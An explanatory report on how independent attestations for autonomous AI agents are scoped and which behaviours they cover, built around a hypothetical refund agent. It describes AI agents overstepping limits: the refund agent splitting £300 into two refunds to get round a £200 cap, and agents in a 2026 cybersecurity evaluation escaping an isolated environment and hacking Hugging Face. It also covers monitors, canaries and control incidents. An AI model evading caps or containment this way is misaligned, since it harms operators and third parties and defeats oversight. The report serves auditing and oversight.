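# What an assurance attestation for an autonomous AI system covers, and how its dimensions of behaviour are chosen

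## What an assurance attestation is and what it contains

An assurance attestation is an independent party's written conclusion on whether a defined subject meets stated criteria. Its purpose is to provide assurance, which is justified confidence among people who rely on a system that a stated claim about it is true. Accountants developed attestations for company accounts and later applied them to other things that outsiders rely on and cannot easily check, such as greenhouse gas emissions or the security of a data centre. Attestations are now also applied to AI agents, which are software systems, usually built on a language model, that choose and carry out actions through tools with limited human involvement.

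An attestation for an agent has to divide the agent's behaviour into named kinds, such as reliability or privacy, and report on each separately. These kinds are called dimensions, and a reader can draw confidence only about the ones the attestation covers. The accounting profession's general rules set out what an attestation must contain and when a set of criteria is good enough to support one, but they do not list dimensions for agents. The main text is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. The core sections of the American attestation standards have the same foundation, according to *Clarified attestation standards issued* in the Journal of Accountancy.

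### The parties, the subject and the evidence

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that answers a shop's customers and issues refunds. The vendor is the responsible party because it is accountable for the agent. The accounting firm or testing laboratory that examines the agent is the practitioner, and the shops deciding whether to install it are the intended users. Every assurance engagement has at least these three parties. The IAASB bars the practitioner from being the responsible party, an intended user or the party that commissions the work. The vendor may still commission the work, so the practitioner's independence depends heavily on the profession's ethical rules about fees, financial interests and recent employment.

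The subject matter is what the practitioner examines, in this case the agent's handling of refund requests. The criteria are the benchmarks for judging it. Applying the criteria to the subject matter produces information, such as the vendor's statement that the agent kept to its refund limit from January to June. The practitioner then gathers evidence on whether that statement is free of material misstatement, which means errors or omissions that could reasonably be expected to influence the users' decisions.

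Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and the IAASB warns that more of it may not make up for poor quality. Direct observation is usually more reliable than asking, as are written records than later recollection. For the refund agent, the practitioner's own trials would therefore usually be better evidence than the vendor's description of its behaviour. The practitioner must also weigh evidence that contradicts the claim. In *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, goes further by saying that assessors should try to make the system misbehave, and that if they find no negative evidence, they have probably not looked hard enough.

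The IAASB uses the term "attestation engagement" only when someone other than the practitioner does the measuring, as the vendor did above. If the practitioner measures the agent and reports the results, the work is a "direct engagement", even if the vendor signs a statement afterwards. Independent testing of agents often fits the second description better. Both kinds end in an independent written conclusion against stated criteria, so the broader sense of attestation covers both.

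### What the conclusion commits the practitioner to

The practitioner's conclusion gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion that the agent complied with the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, typically examines fewer items or relies more on inquiries, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material failure. American practitioners call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review.

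Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is ordinarily expressed as a number. According to the IAASB, limited assurance can range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, which is why the report must summarise the work behind it. Two limited assurance conclusions about an agent could be worded identically even if one rested on interviews and a few dozen trial conversations and the other on something close to a full test programme. A practitioner who fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to drop to limited assurance for that reason.

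If the subject has several aspects, the practitioner may give a separate conclusion on each, and the level of assurance may differ between them. For example, a report could give reasonable assurance that the refund agent kept customers' data private but only limited assurance that it resisted manipulation.

Practitioners also have standard ways to report problems. A qualified conclusion is favourable "except for" a described matter. Practitioners give an adverse conclusion when a misstatement is both material and pervasive, and a disclaimer when they could not obtain the evidence to reach any conclusion.

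The conclusion may concern one date or a period. A report as at 30 June might establish that a refund check existed and was well designed on that day, whereas a report for January to June would have to establish that it kept working. Accountants who examine service companies call a report on a period a type 2 report. Linford & Co explain in *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* that it covers whether controls operated effectively throughout the specified period. The IAASB notes that assurance over a period is generally harder to obtain. Even then, the practitioner does not conclude whether a process will go on working and has no duty to carry out further procedures once the report is dated, although a vendor can change an agent's model or instructions the following week.

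All of this goes into a signed and dated written report, which also identifies the criteria and sets out any significant inherent limitations and each party's responsibilities. Practitioners may use a symbol, such as a badge on a vendor's website, only if the report is readily available with it.

### When criteria are good enough

Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner must determine whether the criteria are suitable. The IAASB sets five tests for suitability, shown here with failures that a refund agent might produce.

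| Test | What the IAASB requires of the criteria | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps users to decide | A politeness score, when the shop is deciding whether to let the agent move money |
| Completeness | The information omits no relevant factor that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions | Criteria for accuracy and privacy, with nothing on unauthorised refunds |
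| Reliability | Different practitioners in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results | "The agent acts sensibly", with no measure of sense |
| Neutrality | The information is free from bias | A set of trial tasks that the vendor chose because the agent does well on them |
| Understandability | Users can understand the information | An index of 0.83 with no account of what it counts |

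The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has a similar but shorter list. Secureframe's *SOC 2 trust principles*, a compliance vendor's summary, gives the attributes as relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. Objectivity corresponds to neutrality, and measurability to reliability.

The requirement for reliability rules out many of the principles that people would like to see in an attestation on AI. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests testing a law or regulation by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as properly prepared under it. If they could, the text is too vague to use alone, and management has to write down how it has applied the rule. "The agent respects customers' privacy" would fail this test. A list of the data fields the agent may read and the people it may disclose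 them to is much more likely to pass.

Relevance and completeness raise a different difficulty because both depend on the users' decisions. To choose the attestation's dimensions, someone has to judge who will rely on the conclusion and what could change their decisions. An inventory of the agent's features can't settle this. The IAASB holds the practitioner responsible for checking that judgement. If the criteria turn out to be unsuitable after work has begun, the practitioner must consider withdrawing, and must modify the conclusion if they continue. Sustainability assurance, another young field, has faced the same problem. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, published *SAAEPS 1* (2018) to help practitioners decide, before accepting an engagement, whether the subject and the criteria were fit for assurance.

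If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the subject, the practitioner may report on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. The IAASB suggests that practitioners consider whether an organisation is presenting its good results and leaving out more significant ones that are worse. It also treats the question of who selected the criteria as relevant to whether an engagement has a rational purpose, and looks more favourably on an engagement where the intended users helped select them. The practitioner therefore has more to examine when a vendor picks its own dimensions.

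Practitioners can avoid some of this work by using criteria from law, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent due process. They may presume such criteria are suitable if the criteria are relevant to the users' needs and nothing indicates otherwise. Whether this presumption applies to a scheme written for agents, such as AIUC-1, depends on how the scheme was developed.

The tests can also conflict. Whether an agent conceals its mistakes from its operator is plainly relevant to a decision to install it, so leaving concealment out would make the set of dimensions less complete. But including it would make the set less reliable if two laboratories cannot measure it consistently. The IAASB leaves the relative importance of the tests to professional judgement. A practitioner can use its rules to reject a bad set of dimensions, but they include no procedure for finding a good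 one.

### From a dimension to a finding

A dimension is too broad to test directly, so getting from its name to a result takes several steps. The refund agent example below illustrates them with invented figures.

The dimension is whether the agent keeps to its authorised scope, meaning the actions, data and resources it has permission to use for its task. The requirement, a specific condition that must hold within that dimension, is that no customer receives more than £200 on one order unless an employee has approved it. The vendor's control is a check in the payment software that rejects any single refund above £200 without an approval code. The practitioner tests the agent by sending it 400 refund requests in a copy of the shop's system and comparing the payments with the orders. Some requests come from customers who argue, and some have instructions hidden in attached documents. The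 finding is that in six cases the agent paid out £300 as two refunds of £150.

The agent broke the requirement six times in 400, even though the control worked as designed every time. The practitioner must judge whether those breaches are material to a shop's decision. If they are, the conclusion on authorised scope cannot be clean.

The requirement may capture only part of the dimension (it may leave out refunds to the wrong person, for example), and the test may exercise only part of the requirement. Dstl explains that in traditional engineering, a concise statement of intent is broken down into requirements for precise low-level behaviour, so that easily tested details can support a judgement about the whole system. In AI-based systems this breakdown is much less precise, and the pieces of evidence fit together less well. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence about the dimension than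 it would be for conventional software.

### Three objects of assurance

The split refund also shows why it matters what the practitioner examined. The practitioner might examine how the organisation manages AI, including whether the vendor has policies, assigns responsibility and investigates incidents. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers this. The practitioner might instead examine the controls around a service, as in a SOC 2 report. Accountants prepare these reports using the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) to evaluate the design and operating effectiveness of controls. The third possibility is to examine the behaviour of a particular agent, meaning what it does when requests arrive. The vendor in the example could earn a clean report on its management and another on its payment check while the agent went on splitting refunds.

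Engineers and researchers also distinguish process from product. Dstl separates confidence in how people developed a system from confidence in the finished item, and expects a full argument to use both, partly because product testing may be limited in scope and time. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that examines both process and outcomes, and describes trials on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation tool. The method relies on the widely accepted premise that good process shapes later behaviour. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown this, and say that rigorous validation would take long-running studies across several domains. Without those studies, a clean report on management is indirect evidence about an agent's behaviour.

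The accounting standards could cover all three objects. The IAASB lists both "systems and processes" and "behavior" among possible subjects, but its examples of behaviour are the conduct of organisations, such as corporate governance and human resource practices. Attesting to what software does on its own initiative extends the category beyond those examples. As with any subject, the software's behaviour must be identifiable, and practitioners must be able to measure it consistently.

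### Certification and the computing sense of attestation

Certification is a certifying body's decision that a subject conforms to a standard, usually shown by a certificate with an expiry date. An attestation report gives more detail, including the level of assurance, the work done, any exceptions, and the date or period its conclusion covers. Companies commonly hold certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but ICAEW does not regard the standard alone as suitable criteria for an attestation. Practitioners need it converted into control objectives specific to the organisation.

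In computer security, "attestation" instead means a cryptographic proof of what software a machine ran. The hardware computes a digest of the loaded program and signs it with a protected key, and a remote party checks the signature and compares the digest with the expected value. The proof identifies the program but does not show whether it behaves well. A shop could use these runtime records to check that the software in service matches the version the practitioner tested.

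## Defining the system and the conditions under which the assurance holds

The name "the refund agent" does not identify one system, so an attestation on it would mean little. Two shops can install the same product and connect it differently. One might let it pay refunds of any size, while the other only lets it look up orders. A conclusion that the agent never overpays a customer could then be true only at the second shop.

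The attestation has to specify at least the system's model version, harness, tools, credentials, data, environment, operator and purpose. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions. The model and harness shape what the agent tries to do, while its tools and credentials limit what it can do. The data matters because an agent that sees only yesterday's payment records may refund the same order twice. The environment determines whether the agent's actions reach real customers. The operator decides who can change the settings and who handles the claims the agent passes on. The purpose is needed to judge whether a refund was correct, since one shop's policy may allow a goodwill payment that another's forbids.

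### The deployment as the unit of assurance

A proposal from financial services, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), builds assurance around this whole configuration. It was circulated for comment in September 2026 as a working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons. It defines an Agent Reliability Profile as a structured record of evidence about one agent in use. A Profile covers a deployment rather than a vendor, product or model release. To identify the deployment, it must record at least the model and version, the harness and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and when the configuration was in force.

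Their reason is that an agent with read-only access in a test environment carries a different risk from the same product with live credentials. A vendor's assessment can support a Profile but can't replace one. If a shop installs the agent with wider permissions than the practitioner tested, an attestation that the vendor commissioned is only background evidence about the shop's own system.

Each Profile makes one claim, that the agent functions reliably within a stated boundary. Hsu and colleagues write the boundary of a deployment D as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). T is the autonomy tier, meaning how much the agent does by itself. O is the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the setting in which a system is meant to work, including its use case, data, customers and jurisdiction. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action the agent may and may not take, and C is the set of controls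 around it. The practitioner can test each part. For example, the claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow a prohibited action, and the claim about controls fails if a control is documented but missing from the running software.

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo, from reading a record to creating other agents. Paying a refund would fall under moving funds, which the draft labels irreversible. A £20 refund and a large bank transfer are in the same class, so the boundary has to distinguish them separately, with a cap on payments.

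Some agents are difficult to describe one at a time. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY, a bank where 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform. They propose a separate Profile for the platform, whose only claim is that no agent built on it can exceed a stated ceiling. One counterexample would disprove that claim and void the Profile of every agent that depends on it. Agents may also do together what none of them could do alone. For example, one might retrieve data, a second prepare a payment and a third submit it. The practitioner would have to test such a group as a single system.

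A Profile is not always an attestation. The deploying institution can compile one from its own documents or run the tests itself, and an independent assessor runs them only at the third and highest level. The draft reports no trials. The first planned test is to check whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words, which is how the IAASB requires reliable criteria to work.

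### Levels of autonomy

How much an agent does alone affects what can go wrong and who can stop it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice developers make separately from the agent's capability. Its five levels correspond to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

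One example of the five levels keeps the agent's model, tools and environment the same throughout, and the user always makes the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At Level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At Level 2 the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over at any time. At Level 3 the agent plans and does the work, while the user comments and asks for changes. The user only approves at Level 4 and only observes at Level 5.

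Feng and colleagues propose that a third-party body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers. Other developers and agents could use a certificate to learn how an agent behaves, which could help them assess its risks or decide how to connect it to a larger system. In this report's terms, the certificate would cover how much involvement the agent needs, but a shop using the agent for refunds would still need evidence that it handles them properly.

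These levels are awkward to apply to a customer-service agent because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. The refund agent's user is therefore the customer, but the person who can stop a bad refund is an employee of the shop. The Profile's tiers fit this case better because they depend on who or what takes over when the agent can't continue. The table applies them to the refund agent.

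| Tier | The refund agent at this tier | What takes over if it can't continue | What the practitioner would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Suggests an answer and has no power to act | Nothing, because an employee is already doing the task | Accuracy of the suggestions and access to data |
| T1 | Prepares one reply or refund each time an employee asks | The employee | Accuracy of each prepared action |
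| T2 | Works through a claim but waits for an employee to approve every refund | The employee, who is involved throughout | Whether employees really check before approving |
| T3 | Pays small refunds alone and passes other claims to an employee | The employee, after a handoff | Whether the agent passes on the right claims, how soon an employee takes control and what happens in between |
| T4 | Pays within its limits with nobody approving, while software blocks everything else | The software, by entering a safe state | Whether the blocks work and the system can stop, limit damage and recover |

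The tier therefore changes the set of dimensions. An attestation at T0 doesn't need to cover unauthorised payments. At T2 the quality of human review becomes relevant, and at T4 recovery from failure matters much more because nobody is there to step in. But a higher tier isn't always riskier. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human supervisors have stopped paying attention.

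The two proposals also differ in how they establish the level. Feng and colleagues start from the design, although they suggest evaluating autonomy by having users work with the agent on test tasks. Hsu and colleagues require evidence from use. If the logs show that employees approve everything by reflex, they classify the deployment as T3 even if its settings require approval for each action. They suggest inserting harmless but incorrect proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Evidence from use is stronger for an attestation, because a certificate that recorded only the design wouldn't reveal that an employee approves actions without reading them.

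### The refund agent's scope statement

The refund agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, issues refunds of up to £200 and passes larger claims to a person. This description leaves a practitioner with too many open questions. The scope statement below follows the structure of the Profile's worked examples, but its details are invented.

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To settle refund claims from one online shop's retail customers in the United Kingdom under the shop's written refund policy |
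| Operator | The vendor runs the agent and is accountable for it. The shop sets the refund policy and employs the people who handle larger claims |
| Model | One named release of one language model, with fixed settings and no automatic updates |
| Harness | Version 3.1, including its standing instructions, with no memory carried from one claim to the next |
| Tools | Message reader, order lookup, refund payment, customer reply and handoff to an employee |
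| Credentials | Read-only access to orders, and permission to send refunds to the original payment method only |
| Data | The customer's messages and attachments, their orders and earlier refunds, and the refund policy |
| Environment | The shop's live order and payment systems. Tests use a copy with the same permissions |
| Autonomy | T3 |
| Permitted actions | Read messages, look up the customer's orders, refund up to £200 in total on one order, tell the customer the outcome, and pass larger or doubtful claims to an employee |
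| Prohibited actions | Exceed £200 in total on one order without an employee's approval, pay anyone but the original payer, change orders or customer records, disclose one customer's data to another, create other agents, or alter its own permissions |
| Controls | The payment software rejects any single refund above £200 without an approval code. A log records every tool call. Employees staff the handoff queue from 8am to 8pm, and claims wait overnight |
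| Outside the scope | Business customers, telephone calls, messages in languages other than English, and whether the refund policy is fair |
| Period and expiry | Behaviour from 1 January to 30 June. Users should stop relying on the conclusion on 30 September, or earlier if a change could alter the tested behaviour |

The payment check covers only single refunds, so it is narrower than the limit of £200 "in total on one order", and a reader can see this before any testing starts.

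The expiry date is a matter of judgement. The attestations in both of the Profile's worked examples last one month, and a practitioner might prefer that period for an agent the vendor changes often. The exclusions also need care, because an attestation that leaves out messages in other languages gives a shop with many foreign customers very little information about claims made in those languages.

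Accountants already have criteria for this kind of description. A SOC 2 report includes a description of the service company's system, and the AICPA's criteria for that description are separate from the criteria practitioners use to judge the controls. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reported in November that the institute was seeking comment on a proposed update to the description criteria. If an agent's description named the servers and software but omitted the model version or the refund limit, readers could not tell which behaviour the practitioner examined.

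### Changes that end or reopen a conclusion

The practitioner has no duty to keep checking after the report's date, so the report has to specify which later changes affect the assurance. Hsu and colleagues would ordinarily void a Profile after a move into a new domain, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control, new access, a new owner, new ways for agents to delegate to each other, or a model or harness change that could alter tested behaviour. They want Profiles to distinguish these from changes that need only a partial retest and changes that have no effect.

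If the model is replaced, nearly everything the practitioner learned by watching the agent may no longer hold. The new model might split refunds more often than the old one, or never. The finding that the payment software rejects a single refund of £250 would still hold, because that check doesn't depend on the model. A partial retest could therefore repeat the trial conversations without retesting the payment check.

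If the vendor gives the agent a new tool, such as one for changing delivery addresses, the practitioner has no evidence about how the agent uses it. The old results may no longer hold either, because a fraudster could now redirect a parcel and then claim a refund on the grounds that it never arrived. If the vendor raises the refund limit from £200 to £500, the practitioner has not tested how the agent behaves with the higher limit, and each mistake could cost more. Lowering the limit to £100 would usually leave the old evidence about overpayment useful, but the agent would pass more claims to employees and might overload them.

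Nobody has yet established a general rule for when a full retest is needed and when a partial one is enough, and Hsu and colleagues list this among their open research questions. Until then, it is safer to repeat the behavioural tests after any change of model.

The agent's surroundings can also change while the agent stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent evaluated under particular assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can break those assumptions without any change to the model, tools or credentials. A product recall could also break the assumptions behind the refund agent's trials if it brought thousands of claims unlike those tested. A list of software updates would not show these changes, so the scope statement also has to record the conditions of use.

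### Annual audits, periodic retests and shrinking authority

An annual audit suits an agent's behaviour less well than it suits an organisation's policies and access controls, which tend to change slowly. If the vendor replaces the model every two months, the one the practitioner tested may be five or six versions old by the next report. Certificates that expire yearly have the same weakness unless the certifying body also requires reassessment after important changes.

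Periodic retests shorten the gap and can reveal a change that nobody reported, such as a model supplier's unannounced update. The AIUC-1 standard for agents uses retests, and Hsu and colleagues combine a fixed period with expiry on any material change. They also consider revoking a Profile automatically every few days or weeks unless someone renews it with fresh information. But more frequent tests cost more, and the agent can still misbehave between them.

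Shajari proposes linking what an agent may do to the evidence that currently supports it. Under this approach, called Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, a piece of evidence e counts at time t only if it meets two conditions:

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test result may become invalid with age, or it may remain valid but no longer apply because conditions have changed. Evidence that is still valid and applicable supports claims about the agent, and a policy converts those claims into permissions. The permissions can shrink and recover, but they can never exceed a ceiling set by the responsible person or organisation.

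If the vendor updates the refund agent's model on Monday, the earlier test results no longer apply because they describe the old model. The shop's policy might then require an employee to approve every refund. If a retest on Thursday goes well, the agent could regain its £200 limit, but nothing in the system could raise it to £300.

The design also covers actions that have been authorised but not yet carried out. Each change in the agent's authority creates a new version number, and before carrying out an action, the software checks that the version it was authorised under is still current. In Shajari's example, the agent's trading limit shrinks while an order authorised under version 41 is in a queue. The software rejects the order because version 42 is now in force. Without this check, an approved refund could go out after the agent had lost its permission to pay.

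Shajari tested the design with controlled scenarios in a trading prototype connected to a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as intended, and its local gateway rejected out-of-date orders. This is evidence that one implementation works as designed in one field, and Shajari claims no more. The approach depends on the software detecting relevant changes. If the supplier alters the model without notice and the software misses the change, the agent keeps its full authority. Someone must also write down in advance the conditions under which each test result applies, which is difficult when nobody knows exactly what affects a language model's behaviour.

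Reducing an agent's authority limits the harm it can do while evidence is missing, but it doesn't renew the practitioner's conclusion. The practitioner could still test this control by updating the model in a copy of the shop's system and checking that the agent loses its power to pay. For the refund agent, the best arrangement would probably combine an annual examination of the vendor's controls, retests at fixed intervals and after important changes, and an automatic loss of payment rights until each retest is complete.

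### What a TRACE record proves

These arrangements depend on knowing which system actually ran. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for recording this. It uses attestation in the computing sense, with records signed by hardware. OPAQUE, which sells technology for protecting data while computers process it, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would provide neutral governance for the specification.

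The page for *TRACE v0.1*, an early release on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, includes a sample record for a payments agent. The record contains digests, which are short codes that change if the file they are computed from changes. One digest identifies the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Another identifies the policy on the agent's actions, and a separate entry shows that the software was enforcing that policy. The record also includes a measurement of the running environment, the number of tool calls, a digest of their transcript and a verifier's appraisal. A recipient can check each field without contacting the issuer.

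A shop could compare these entries with the scope statement. If the digest of the weights differed from the one in the attestation, the shop would know the agent was running a model the practitioner had not tested. It could then suspend refunds the same day instead of waiting for the next audit to reveal the change. This only works if someone can supply the digest. A vendor that accesses its model through another company's service would depend on that company to provide it.

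Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports OPAQUE's argument that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. The company cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the argument, but it is right that a practitioner can't tell what ran from the vendor's documents alone.

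A sound TRACE record still doesn't show that the agent behaved acceptably. The policy digest identifies the policy but doesn't show that its rules are adequate. The transcript digest can reveal later tampering only if someone has kept the transcript, and a person or another program has to read the transcript to judge the calls. If the refund agent exceeded its limit by splitting a refund, the record could correctly show the approved model, the approved policy in force and an unaltered list of calls, and the practitioner would have to compare the payments with the order to find the breach.

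## Which behaviours of an autonomous system need assurance

An auditor could examine the refund agent's software thoroughly and still miss the split refunds, because the payment check works, the agent's credentials are as narrow as the vendor claims and the log is complete. The fault lies in how the agent used permissions it properly held. A shop deciding whether to install the agent therefore needs an attestation that names the behaviours in which such faults occur, and the practitioner needs something to count for each behaviour.

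### What a conventional software audit leaves out

Security auditors mainly check whether the wrong people can get into a system and whether the right people have only the access they need. This works fairly well for human staff because access is not the only thing that restrains them. Shajari observes that an employee who is able and permitted to do something may still refrain because it would be improper or would need someone else's approval. Supervision, professional duty and the risk of dismissal reinforce that restraint. An agent has no job to lose, and its operator can't assume that it will notice when a permitted action would be wrong. For example, a clerk with the refund agent's permissions would probably realise that two refunds of £150 break a £200 limit, but the agent might not.

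The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) now treat this kind of failure as a separate category, the "control incident". Their joint *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) defines it as an incident in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the scope of the task or keep humans in charge of it. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

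National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the system is the source of the incident, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which it is the target. Its examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, so the refund agent's split payments could qualify if they were significant and nobody had directed them.

Several companies had asked for a definition of this kind. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026). At a NIST workshop on the subject in May, attended by more than 400 people, participants reported that monitoring networks, devices and identities may not capture changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent (ExecutiveGov, *NIST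 Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). They also said that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. At the end of April, security agencies from five countries had listed behaviour as a separate risk, alongside privileges, design and configuration, structure, and accountability (Edwards, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, 2026).

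Conventional auditors would notice credentials that let the agent read every customer's record, and ordinary software testing would catch a currency error. But auditors have few established methods for testing whether an agent keeps to limits that no software enforces, gives in to a persuasive customer, admits its failures or behaves differently when other agents are present.

### The federal practices for agent incidents

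The three agencies set out ten voluntary practices in five stages, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The last column of the table adds examples of evidence a practitioner might request.

| Stage | Key practices | Evidence a practitioner might request |
|---|---|---|
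| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | The agent's actual permissions, and the record of a response drill |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | A written boundary for the agent, and results of attempts to defeat the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Logs that the agent cannot alter, and a timed shutdown test |
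| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | The checks that staff completed before restarting the agent |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | The dates on which the operator told each party |

National Law Review reports that operators should build their controls expecting agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want outside auditors to assess the controls, monitoring and incident detection. Senior leaders should allow a training run, evaluation or deployment to start only if they are satisfied with the level of risk.

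In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, criticises the choice of audience because none of the organisations harmed in recent incidents was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects that the monitoring covers the model, harness, host and network but omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent in use acts. A security vendor has an interest in making that point, but it applies to the refund agent, whose power to pay comes from a credential.

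Nearly all the practices describe what an organisation should do, so a practitioner who confirmed all ten would have good evidence about the vendor's controls but little about how often the agent misbehaves. The detection stage comes closest to addressing behaviour because operators have to define each agent's security boundaries and intended actions. Nine behaviours cover most of what that definition would need for the refund agent, although schemes group and name them differently.

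### Doing the task correctly and consistently

A correct refund decision matches the shop's policy and the facts of the order. A consistent agent reaches the same decision for the same kind of claim. If two customers returned kettles with the same fault and only the one who wrote politely got her money back, the agent would be inconsistent.

The practitioner can measure both qualities by running each trial claim several times. Suppose the agent decides correctly in 95% of runs. If its errors are random, it will get a given claim right in all five of five runs only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If it instead gets the same 5% of claims wrong every time, the average is still 95%, but the vendor can identify those claims and send them to an employee. The report should therefore give the average and show how errors are distributed across claims.

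The acceptable error rate depends on the use. A system that decides 10,000 claims a month makes 500 wrong decisions at 95% accuracy and ten at 99.9%. Princeton researchers argued in their submission to NIST that critical infrastructure needs between 99.9% and 99.999%, according to the Technology Policy Institute.

An accuracy score doesn't measure what the agent leaves out. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) asked a set of chatbot characters running on one model the same questions. Every character answered the factual questions correctly. But when asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character written as a physics student mentioned that the answer differs in computer arithmetic. Likewise, the refund agent could correctly refuse a refund but not mention that the policy allows an exchange.

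### Staying within authorised scope

An agent leaves its authorised scope when it does or uses something without permission, as the refund agent did by splitting refunds. The best-known failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating agents on cybersecurity in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got online and broke into Hugging Face. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reported in its newsletter that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

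Lebanon24's Arabic news report *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays the view that the agents were trying to get solutions to problems they had failed to solve, and that OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded the behaviour. A practitioner can report a breach without settling the agents' motive, which has to be inferred, because the boundary and the crossing are on record.

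A practitioner can measure the share of trial runs in which an agent acts outside its scope. Suppose they test the refund agent with two models in the same simulated shop, with one of its safeguards switched off. The agent overpays a customer without approval in 30% of runs with the first model and 6% with the second.

These figures describe models without one of their usual safeguards, so they don't predict how often the released product would do the same. They also count only completed overpayments. A model that tried just as often but failed more would score better, so the measure combines a model's tendency to act outside its scope with its skill at doing so. A practitioner should also count attempts.

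Actual rates may be far lower. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. It doesn't name the laboratory, and its figure is third-hand. The rate depends on how often the trials give the agent both an opportunity and a reason to leave its scope. For the refund agent, a demanding trial would involve a customer who is plainly owed £300 and asks for it at midnight, when no employee is on duty to approve it.

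Developers have begun to hold back products that don't reliably stay within their authorised scope. In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to do so reliably in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

In live use, an operator can place canaries, decoy items that reveal when an agent has reached something outside its bounds. The Vanguard USA lists them among the methods that the federal agencies suggest. Canaries and trial counts both require someone to define the agent's bounds beforehand. The agencies include breaches of "implicit" policies in their definition, but two practitioners could easily disagree about what an operator had implied. The criteria for an attestation would need to state as many of those implied limits as possible.

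### Choosing and using tools correctly

Tool use covers whether the agent picks a suitable tool, gives it the right details, reads the result correctly and stops when the job is done. For example, if a refund agent sent a payment again because the payment service was slow to respond, the customer would receive the money twice.

Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a security vendor's list of failures, describes one such case. A software engineer gave an agent, OpenClaw, access to his messaging account so that it could send a daily news digest. The agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. He had granted the access himself, so a check of permissions alone would have found nothing wrong.

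The practitioner can record the share of tool calls that are correct, duplicated or unnecessary. Small error rates add up because one request may lead to many calls. The security company BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks, in response to some 132,000 requests, according to Lebanon24's summary of its research. That is nearly ten commands per request. If each of ten calls is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, all ten will be correct only about 90% of the time.

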